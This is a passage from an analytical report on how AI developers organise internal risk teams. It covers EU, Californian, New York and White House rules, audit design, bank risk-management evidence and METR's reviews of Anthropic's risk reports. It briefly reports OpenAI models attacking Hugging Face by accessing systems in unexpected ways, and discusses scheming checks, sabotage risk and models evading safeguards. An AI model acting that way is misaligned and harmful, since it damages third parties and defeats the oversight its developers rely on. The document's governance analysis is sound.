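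Changes to launches are the hardest evidence to dismiss, and OpenAI's record on them since July looks fairly good. It paused training for two weeks and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after the merger, so having the safety organisation under a research executive evidently did not prevent either decision. But the Hugging Face incident made caution much easier to defend inside the company that summer, so these decisions don't show how the new structure works in ordinary times.

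To find out whether the merger changed how OpenAI responded to warnings, an investigator would have to look at those that never reached the newspapers. They could take every written objection to a launch from the six months on either side of the merger, remove the dates and names, and ask outside experts to rate how serious each one was. If, for example, OpenAI delayed or changed the launch after 60% of the serious objections before July but 30% afterwards, the merger would be a plausible cause. The investigator would also have to compare the number of objections in each period, because staff who expect to be overruled may stop writing them down.

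## What do laws, standards and auditors require?

To read a company's written objections to a launch, an investigator would need the company's consent or a legal power to demand them. The EU has had such a power over developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, since August 2026. California, New York and the White House have their own rules. Most of these rules require a company to decide who is responsible for a risk, but let it choose whether to create a team for it.

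| Instrument | Who follows it | What it asks of internal organisation | Start | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable models on the EU market; signing the code is voluntary | Under the code, separate roles for oversight, ownership, support and assurance | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | The EU's AI Office |
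| California's SB 53 | Mainly developers of very large models with yearly revenue above $500 million | Internal practices that ensure staff follow the published framework | January 2026 | The state's attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Similar to California | January 2027 | A new state office and the attorney general |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | A team to monitor model safety, internal controls and a board committee | December 2026 and January 2027 | An auditor that each company hires |
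| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation, voluntarily | Documented roles and lines of communication | 2023 | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation, voluntarily | Assigned roles, internal audits and reviews by management | 2023 | Certification bodies |

### The EU's four roles

The most detailed rules on internal organisation are in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI. The chapter applies only to the few developers whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, and lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign because it thought the code restricted innovation,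 but that it must still comply with the Act.

Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces the full text on an unofficial website. Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles:

- Oversight belongs to a committee of the board, such as a risk committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- Ownership belongs to the executives who run research or product development. They manage the risks that their work creates, and can pass parts of the job to managers below them.
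- Support and monitoring, which includes conducting risk assessments, belongs to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer. This person must not also be responsible for the research or product work that may create the risk.
- Assurance belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the other arrangements are adequate.

This arrangement closely follows the three lines model. A signatory that adopts all of it, as far as is appropriate to its risks, counts as meeting the measure. A signatory may also choose a different arrangement if that suits its structure. Small companies have lighter duties.

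At Halvern, the head of research would own the risks of the shared model, and the chief risk officer would monitor them. The code does not require a team under the chief risk officer, but one executive could hardly assess a large model alone. A separate measure requires the board to oversee whether everyone with a role has enough staff, money, information and computing power. If Halvern's research division kept its models from the central team until two days before release, the directors would have to consider whether the team's access was "appropriate" for the risks, a word that gives them a lot of discretion.

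Two recent reorganisations fit these rules to different degrees. Mia Glaese, a research executive, oversees OpenAI's safety teams. If she held the monitoring role while also running research that creates systemic risk, OpenAI could not rely on the standard arrangement. It could still give the role to another executive, or argue that its own structure works just as well. Google's transfer of its responsibility team to global affairs achieves the separation from research and products that the code asks for, though the code does not require risk staff to be separate from the company's lobbyists.

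The code also covers only part of Halvern's work. It applies to harms such as help with biological weapons, loss of control over a model and large-scale manipulation. If the job-ranking program treated women unfairly, that would more naturally fall under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Those rules will require a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff. The EU has postponed the rules to December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

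The AI Office can request documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If Halvern had a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. Signatories must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments so they can show them to the AI Office on request. An official could therefore ask what happened to a particular objection. Staff can also alert the office through a confidential whistleblower tool.

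### California and New York

If Halvern's revenue and model are large enough, California's SB 53 requires it to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry it out. Those practices could involve Halvern's fifteen-person team or just one executive with a checklist.

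Two other provisions matter more to a central team: large developers must assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and they must regularly send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Someone at Halvern would therefore have to examine the research division's unreleased model.

The law also protects employees from retaliation for reporting a catastrophic danger, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, as it is for most members of a central AI risk team. An engineer on the homework tutor's team who found the same danger might have to rely on California's more general protections. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel and pass the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter, so a report can reach them without a manager softening it first.

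The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A week's delay to the tutor would cost Halvern twice that, and a delay to the shared model would presumably cost far more. The possible fine is therefore a weak reason to postpone a launch, although a lawsuit would also damage the company's reputation.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required each large developer to name senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and each repeat violation can bring a penalty of up to $3 million. A new oversight office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers and so is used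 to examining whether a risk department does its job.

A company can largely meet EU and California requirements with one document. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws primarily on the EU code and secondarily on SB 53, and includes a section on responsibilities, resources and risk culture. Such a template saves a small company months of drafting, but it also makes it easy to publish a sound description of a risk function that barely exists.

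### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the EU code, are not among the six. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as part of a self-regulatory approach. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate internal and external auditors' reports. The accord does not settle whether these steps should later become law.

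The companies set dates when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December each is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, adds that the controls should ensure that models do not access digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways". OpenAI's models accessed systems in this way when they attacked Hugging Face in July.

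Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They also arrive a month before the minimum standards are due, so they cannot yet test whether a company meets its standards. The company may instead ask them to help write the standards, and they would then be auditing their own work. The board committee's first meeting is due by the same day as the standards, so the directors will probably see plans instead of test results.

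Unlike the EU code, the accord asks for a team. But the team's stated job is to monitor, and a company could meet the deadline by naming people who already report to the head of research as the team. The code provides for an executive who is independent of research and products, but it doesn't prescribe any staff for that executive. Google and OpenAI, which are party to both, would need a team under such an executive to get the benefit of each.

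The task force has limited means of enforcing the voluntary accord, which carries no penalty for breaking it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that in October the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head it. The commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, so it might act against a company that falsely advertised its compliance with the accord.

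### Voluntary standards

Companies that want more general guidance often use the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its "Govern" function covers policies, roles and culture. According to Barrett and colleagues, organisations that follow it should empower and train the people responsible for AI risks, and document their roles and lines of communication clearly enough for teams throughout the organisation to understand them. Barrett and colleagues add that, along a supply chain, whoever has substantially better information about a risk or ability to act on it should take responsibility for it. Inside Halvern, that rule would make the tutor's team responsible for the wording of the tutor's filters and the research division responsible for the fault in the shared model.

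ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI across an organisation. Top management must assign roles, and the organisation must audit its own management system and review the results. An outside body can then certify the system, which helps Halvern when a bank asks for proof before buying the customer-service bot. But the certificate covers only the management system, so it gives the bank little idea of how often the bot is wrong.

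### Effective challenge

Bank supervisors have thought longer about what makes a reviewer worth having. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk built around "effective challenge". They meant critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. It depends on three conditions, which Halvern could apply to the specialist who reviews the symptom checker:

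- *Incentives.* The specialist's pay and promotion must not depend on the launch.
- *Competence.* The specialist must understand the test well enough to recognise when the engineers' explanation of a strange result is wrong.
- *Influence.* The specialist needs explicit authority, standing in the company and support from senior managers, so that a sound objection leads to a change.

Kerviel's deception at Société Générale lasted partly because the control staff lacked the second and third conditions, and a separate reporting line helps mainly with the first.

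In April 2026, US regulators replaced the 2011 text with guidance that lets banks match their effort more closely to the risk. The new guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, so it offers a bank little help with Halvern's bot. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority is stricter about accountability. Since May 2024, it has expected banks that use their own models to calculate capital to make a named senior manager responsible for managing model risk. Naming one person makes it harder for departments to leave a problem to each other, but that manager still needs competent staff who can challenge a model's builders.

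### How internal auditors would examine the team

An internal auditor checks whether the central team does what the company says it does. Most of the frameworks that SaferAI compared in 2025 did not mention internal audits. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses how developers could set them up, partly to help signatories of the EU code carry out its assurance role. It distinguishes three levels of audit.

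| Level | What auditors examine | How quickly findings go out of date | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous abilities, and filters under attack | Quickly | Theft of the model, and poor decisions about releasing it |
| System | Access controls, monitoring and incident response | Moderately | How often attacks on the model succeed |
| Governance | Who decides, who can object, and what the board sees | Slowly | Technical controls that fail in practice |

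An audit of Halvern's central team would mostly be at the governance level, which is the cheapest to audit because the work relies on interviews and documents, but can also be the most misleading. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and written incident procedures but suffered a huge data breach in 2017 when attackers used known flaws it had not repaired. Auditors at Halvern should therefore trace a few cases from the records to the product itself. For example, they could pick an entry that records a fix to the drug-dose fault and ask the symptom checker the original question again.

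Besides a reporting line to the board, auditors need some independence from the work they examine. Halvern would probably recruit some auditors from its own safety teams, since few other people understand the tests, and those auditors should wait before examining anything they helped to design. A company can also hire outsiders for all or part of the work. Staff auditors know the company and can see sensitive material without sending it elsewhere, but the public may not trust a company to audit itself. Outside firms look more independent and can start sooner, though they know less about the company and may want to sell it other services. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. Companies can change the arrangement later, as the British bank Monzo did when it moved from fully outsourced audits to a largely in-house function between 2018 and 2024.

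Audits are hard to time when AI models are released so often. Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an average of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so three releases could pass between annual audits. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks and would fit between two releases, but it gives less certainty and takes up the time of safety staff who may already be dealing with an incident. Automatic checks could cover some of the gap between audits. For instance, software could report every week how many days before release the central team received each model, without anyone having to ask the research division.

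The value of an audit also depends on what the auditors are allowed to see. Organisation charts and policies show what the company intends, and detailed procedures show whether its controls make sense, but only interviews, incident records and technical logs show whether staff follow them. Developers have good reasons to guard their most sensitive material, because a stolen model could do great harm, but they can give auditors limited access to it. OpenAI, for example, gave Apollo Research time-limited access to the internal reasoning of two models so that it could look for scheming. If a company refuses access altogether, the auditors should state that they can offer only limited assurance.

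The paper compares these options using reasoning and examples from other industries. It does not test them at an AI developer, so it can't show how many faults an audit would find or whether the company would correct them.

### Paperwork and influence

Suppose auditors examine 40 launches at Halvern, and all 40 have a complete impact assessment with the right signatures. The central team asked for a change before 12 of these launches. Three product heads made the change, and the other nine recorded an exception and launched on schedule. An auditor who checks only that the assessments are complete and signed would report 100% compliance and miss that product heads made only a quarter of the changes the central team asked for.

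Neither figure shows whether the team is effective. Some of the nine exceptions may have been sensible, and the team may have improved many of the other 28 products in unrecorded early conversations. To find out, the auditors would have to read the exceptions, interview both sides, and compare each product's first design with the version Halvern released. That would take much longer than counting signatures, and the result would be harder to defend if a product head complained.

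The current rules mostly make it possible to check a company's documents, which is easier than checking whether its risk team has influence. SB 53 penalises a company that breaks its published framework, so a vague framework is the safest for a company to publish. The EU code comes closer to measuring influence. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people use and managers act on. These are only examples, though, and a company with a well-staffed legal department could still satisfy an official with policies and minutes.

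Records still matter, because without them nobody could prove that a specialist had warned about a launch. But regulators can demand these records, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to tell staff to put less in writing. Halvern could counter this by requiring the central team to sign a statement before every launch, even when the team has no objection. A specialist with serious doubts would then have to record them or sign something false, and an auditor could treat a missing statement as a failure in itself.

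## Does having such a function reduce harm?

Halvern would find it hard to show that its fifteen risk specialists had prevented any harm. It could compare its record with that of a rival that has no central team, but the two companies probably differ in other ways. A careful company is more likely to create such a team and might have had fewer accidents anyway. A company with dangerous products also has more reason to create one, and might still have more accidents. Halvern could compare its own record before and after it set up the team, but incident reports don't include harms that were prevented, such as a child coming to depend on the homework tutor.

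Incident counts are a poor measure of harm because a team that looks harder finds more incidents. Suppose Halvern's staff reported 20 harmful failures in the year before the team existed and 42 in the year after. The increase could be due to closer scrutiny rather than more failures.

| | Harmful failures | Share that staff notice | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the team | 100 | 20% | 20 |
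| After, if the team prevents 30 failures | 70 | 60% | 42 |
| After, if the team prevents none | 100 | 42% | 42 |

A director who sees only the last column can't tell whether the team prevented 30 failures or none, and might conclude that it had made the products more dangerous.

Rewarding people for low counts would distort the counts further. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) records a workshop at which Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley warned that rewarding people for being accident-free can encourage them not to report accidents. David Bates of Harvard said that safety work in medicine often relies on staff reporting problems spontaneously, and so reduces harm less than it should. He cited a study in which one in four hospital patients came to harm.

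Halvern could estimate how many failures its staff miss by having two groups search the same conversations separately. Suppose the product team finds 30 failures, the central team finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The product team has found 12 of the central team's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all failures, there are 50 in total, and the two groups together found 38 and missed 12. The true total is probably higher, because both groups tend to notice the obvious failures. But by repeating the exercise every year, Halvern could see whether failures were falling, which it cannot tell from the number of reports.

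This method doesn't work for catastrophes because they are too rare. Suppose a central team halves a company's chance of a severe failure from 2% a year to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need a combined 2,300 years or so of records from companies with such a team, and as many from companies without one. With twenty companies in each group, collecting those records would take more than a century.

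### Risk management and losses at US banks

Banks are easier to study because share prices register bad news every day and companies listed on the stock market must disclose a good deal about their management. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined 72 large US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. From annual reports and other filings for 1994 to 2009, they scored the strength of each bank's risk management on six features:

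- whether the bank had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with experience in finance
- whether the committee met more often than the average

They combined the six into an index. Their main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about twelve or thirteen days). Across the sample, the average fall was 4.7%.

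Banks with stronger risk management had lower tail risk the following year. An increase of one standard deviation in the index, roughly the step from an average bank to one in the top sixth, was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk in comparisons between banks and 13.2% lower tail risk in comparisons of the same bank across years. These differences correspond to an average fall on a very bad day of about 4.4% or 4.1%, instead of 4.7%. During the crisis years of 2007 and 2008, banks that had scored higher beforehand also had fewer bad loans and better returns.

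These are useful but modest reductions, and the risk managers may not have caused them. A cautious bank might both avoid dangerous loans and give its risk staff high status. Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of this in the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The banks that suffered most did not then strengthen their risk management most, so they do not seem to have learned from their losses. Their risk management scores stayed lower than other banks' in the years that followed. This suggests that a bank's habits are fairly fixed and influence both its risks and its controls.

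Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of fixed habits, but a bank could still become more cautious and strengthen its risk office in the same year. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. The link with tail risk remained. The test assumes that the changes at similar banks had no other connection with a bank's later risks. That is debatable, because Congress relaxed restrictions on what banks could do in 1999, which may have changed the business of similar-sized banks as well as their risk offices. Ellul and Yerramilli think both that risk managers restrain their colleagues and that banks' appetites for risk change, and they consider the two effects very difficult to separate.

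The study also doesn't show which feature a company should copy. When the researchers tested the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight in place of the full index, neither was significantly linked to changes in a bank's tail risk over time.

### Risk officers who reported to the board

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied the reporting line in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. Of the 372 US banks in their data, only 85, mostly larger ones, disclosed enough about their risk officers' reporting lines. These banks' shares lost an average of 26% between July 2007 and December 2008. After adjusting for size, capital and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had returns 24 percentage points higher than other banks. Where the officer reported to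 the chief executive, returns were 28 points lower.

The difference supports the common advice that a risk team should report to the board. Aebi and colleagues' explanation is also plausible: a chief executive who wants growth has reasons to ignore a risk officer who wants to limit it. But of the 85 banks, only seven had a risk officer who reported to the board and six had one who reported to the chief executive, so a few unusual banks could have produced much of the result. The effect is also suspiciously large for a single reporting line, given that the average bank lost 26%. Aebi and colleagues had no equivalent of Ellul and Yerramilli's test using similar banks, and they acknowledge that characteristics they couldn't measure might explain the link.

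Their other findings are reasons not to copy a structure without asking how it works. Having the risk officer on the executive board made no significant difference to returns. Banks with a risk committee did worse, unless the committee met often. On one set of estimates, a bank with a committee did better than a similar bank without one only if the committee met at least about seven times a year. The committees in the sample averaged about four meetings. Banks with more finance experts on their boards did no better, and on some estimates did worse.

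Both studies measure harm mainly by what happened to shareholders. This makes some sense for a bank, where a collapse in the share price often accompanies losses that also threaten customers and taxpayers. Shareholder returns would be a poor measure of Halvern's safety, because a child's dependence on the tutor could raise revenue for years.

### When the law required a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act, a US banking law passed in 2010, provided something closer to an experiment. It required banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and rules under the act required those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) compared 14 banks that had to add a committee with 38 that already had one, and four banks that had to appoint a chief risk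 officer with 19 that already had one.

Share prices became steadier in both groups after the law, but the banks that had to change did not improve more than the others. Daily price swings at the four banks that had to appoint a risk officer were larger than the comparison predicted, by nearly a quarter of the typical level. This result disappeared when the researchers left out the crisis years of 2008 and 2009, and four banks are too few to show that risk officers make a bank more dangerous. A separate comparison of banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold also found no effect from having a committee.

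The finding of no effect is not conclusive either. The banks that already had a committee or risk officer had become riskier than the rest during the crisis, so their risk had further to fall afterwards. Their recovery could hide a real benefit at the banks that had to change. Balasubramanyan and colleagues point out that their results do not cover banks that freely choose to create a committee.

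The study conflicts less with Ellul and Yerramilli than it first seems to, because it measured whether a committee or officer existed, while Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured status (pay, rank, expertise and frequency of meetings). A bank can comply with a law by appointing someone whom traders ignore. The internal safety teams that AI developers are forming under the White House accord could be ignored in the same way.

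A risk officer might even encourage risk. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017) noted that many banks appointed chief risk officers after regulators introduced policies to control risk at the turn of the century, and that holdings of new and untested derivatives then rose sharply. They suggest that the new officers favoured derivatives because they wanted to maximise returns for a given level of risk. Pernell told the University of Toronto that chief executives had promoted risk experts to show that they were complying with the law. Another suggested cause is moral licensing, in which people feel freer to take risks after doing something responsible. For example, the head of Halvern's consumer unit might approve a bolder memory feature because the company had just hired more risk specialists. However, derivatives can also protect a bank against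 losses, so the size of its holdings is an imperfect measure of danger.

How a company manages risk may matter more than whom it appoints to do so. *Risk governance*, a study of US banks in Cranfield University's repository, found a strong link between tail risk and the board's practices for deciding how much risk to accept. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance*, a review by Ellul (2015), concluded that strong risk management can restrain tail risk if it is compatible with the right business model and culture. However, a company with the right culture might have avoided many of the losses even without strong risk management.

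### Columbia and Archegos

Investigations of disasters show in more detail how a risk function can fail. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers asked for images of the wing during the flight, but managers did not obtain them. On 1 February the damaged wing failed during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died.

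In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed the loss of the shuttle on NASA's organisation as well as the foam. The shuttle programme's safety staff depended largely on the programme itself for money, which weakened them as independent advisers. Safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam but were passive, so engineers could not raise their doubts through them. NASA had also granted waivers for more than 3,000 critical parts, and over a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a review. The board recommended an independent technical authority to control standards and waivers, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for the schedule or budget.

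Years of safe flights had made NASA's old arrangement look sound. After losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, NASA flew 87 missions without another fatal accident. But a run that long would happen about 42% of the time even if every flight had a 1% chance of disaster. The 22 safe flights after Columbia are even weaker evidence about whether the reforms worked, since a run of that length would happen 64% of the time with a 2% risk per flight.

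Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 when Archegos Capital Management, an investment firm that managed one family's money, could not pay for its losing bets on a few shares. The bank's board commissioned an investigation by the law firm Paul, Weiss, which published its report that July. Credit Suisse had a risk unit inside the business that dealt with Archegos and a separate credit risk department, much like a company with both embedded and central staff. The bank's systems had shown a potential loss far above the limit. Staff discussed asking for more collateral, but Archegos stalled and nobody forced it to either pay or close its positions. The head of the unit inside the business had earlier managed the bank's relationship with Archegos.

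The investigators concluded that the controls had detected the danger and that people had failed to act on it. They had little commercial reason to hold back, because Archegos brought the bank only about $16 million in revenue in 2020. At that rate, earning back the loss would have taken more than 300 years. Goldman Sachs also dealt with Archegos but had no material loss. Both banks had risk departments, so having one can't explain the difference.

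Similarly, JPMorgan Chase had both a risk committee on its board and a chief risk officer when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012). But disasters are a biased sample, because boards rarely hire a law firm to investigate a loss that a risk officer prevented. A collection of such reports will therefore make risk functions look weaker than they are.

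### What carries over to AI

An AI company could easily fail in the same ways. If the research division funded Halvern's central team, the team would be in the same position as NASA's safety staff. If the team warned the symptom checker's developers about dangerous doses every week but never set a date after which the product had to go offline, it would be in Credit Suisse's position. A central team can protect itself against both problems with a separate budget and a rule that every serious warning carries a deadline and a consequence for missing it. The two cases don't prove that these measures work, but their absence contributed to both failures, which were very expensive, and the measures themselves cost little.

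The effect sizes found in banks do not apply to AI risk teams. Credit Suisse's staff could compare a potential loss with a limit, both in dollars, but Halvern has no agreed unit for the harm of a child's dependence on a chatbot, so a product head can dispute the size of the problem as well as the remedy. Bank losses also fall partly on the bank, whereas the victims of an AI failure may be third parties, as they were when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. AI also changes faster than banking, so a risk specialist's knowledge of one model may be out of date within months.

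AI companies can measure common faults more easily than NASA could. Halvern can ask its model the same dangerous question thousands of times before release, while NASA could not launch the same shuttle a thousand times to see how often foam would damage the wing. However, a model may behave differently in use than it does in tests.

### The missing studies of AI companies

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that compares harm at AI companies with different risk structures. Most research on responsible AI staff describes their work and the obstacles they face, and hardly any of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed were controlled experiments. Surveys in which companies rate their own governance are a poor substitute. A manager who thinks the company is well run will probably rate both its committees and its safety highly, so the two ratings will match even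 if the committees achieve nothing. Such surveys also tend to measure activities, such as audits and bias tests, instead of harm.

Combining existing public information would not settle whether such a function reduces harm. OpenAI ranked near the top for risk governance in SaferAI's 2025 comparison, and a year later it had the Hugging Face incident. This doesn't show that good governance on paper is useless, because OpenAI was running some of the most capable models in the world, which can do more damage when they escape control, and it reported what had happened. A company with weaker models and no monitoring might have had no incidents on its public record.

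### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best available evidence on outcomes comes from outsiders who assess a company's claims about its remaining risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Two other people reviewed the report internally, and METR reviewed it independently. The claim covered all the models Anthropic had deployed as of that summer, so assessing the risk required a view across the company that a product safety team would not have.

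METR was less satisfied with part of the next report, from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic supplied unpublished material, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. By May, METR (2026) had written an updated review that anticipated changes to the public version. Outside review can therefore improve a company's argument, but a better argument does not in itself make a model safer.

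Anthropic's report of August 2026 covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended goals was low. METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October. Its best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

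The reason for the low risk matters as much as the level. Suppose a catastrophe at Halvern requires a model to attempt something harmful, to be capable of it, and to get past the safeguards. If the probabilities are 10%, 1% and 50%, the overall risk is 0.05%. A new version with a 50% chance of being capable raises the risk to 2.5%, fifty times as much, even though nobody has weakened a safeguard. To bring the risk back to 0.05%, Halvern would have to reduce the safeguards' failure rate from 50% to 1%. This would be difficult because a more capable model would probably also be better at evading the safeguards. A company whose models have been too weak to cause a catastrophe therefore can't cite its clean record as evidence that its risk team works.

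METR's review also shows why it is risky to judge a company by what it publishes. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But Anthropic also disclosed problems that many companies would have kept quiet. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discusses one of them, an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources. If outsiders counted only published failures, Anthropic could look worse than a company that had never checked for them.

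The reviews don't show how much risk there would have been without Anthropic's risk staff, because METR had no otherwise identical company to compare it with. A later comparison might partly fill this gap. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered misalignment risks from AI agents used inside the companies. The assessment ended in March, before the summer's reorganisations at OpenAI and Google. If METR repeated it with the same methods, researchers could see whether the risk had changed more at those two companies than at Anthropic and Meta, though they would have to allow for the controls OpenAI tightened after the Hugging Face incident.
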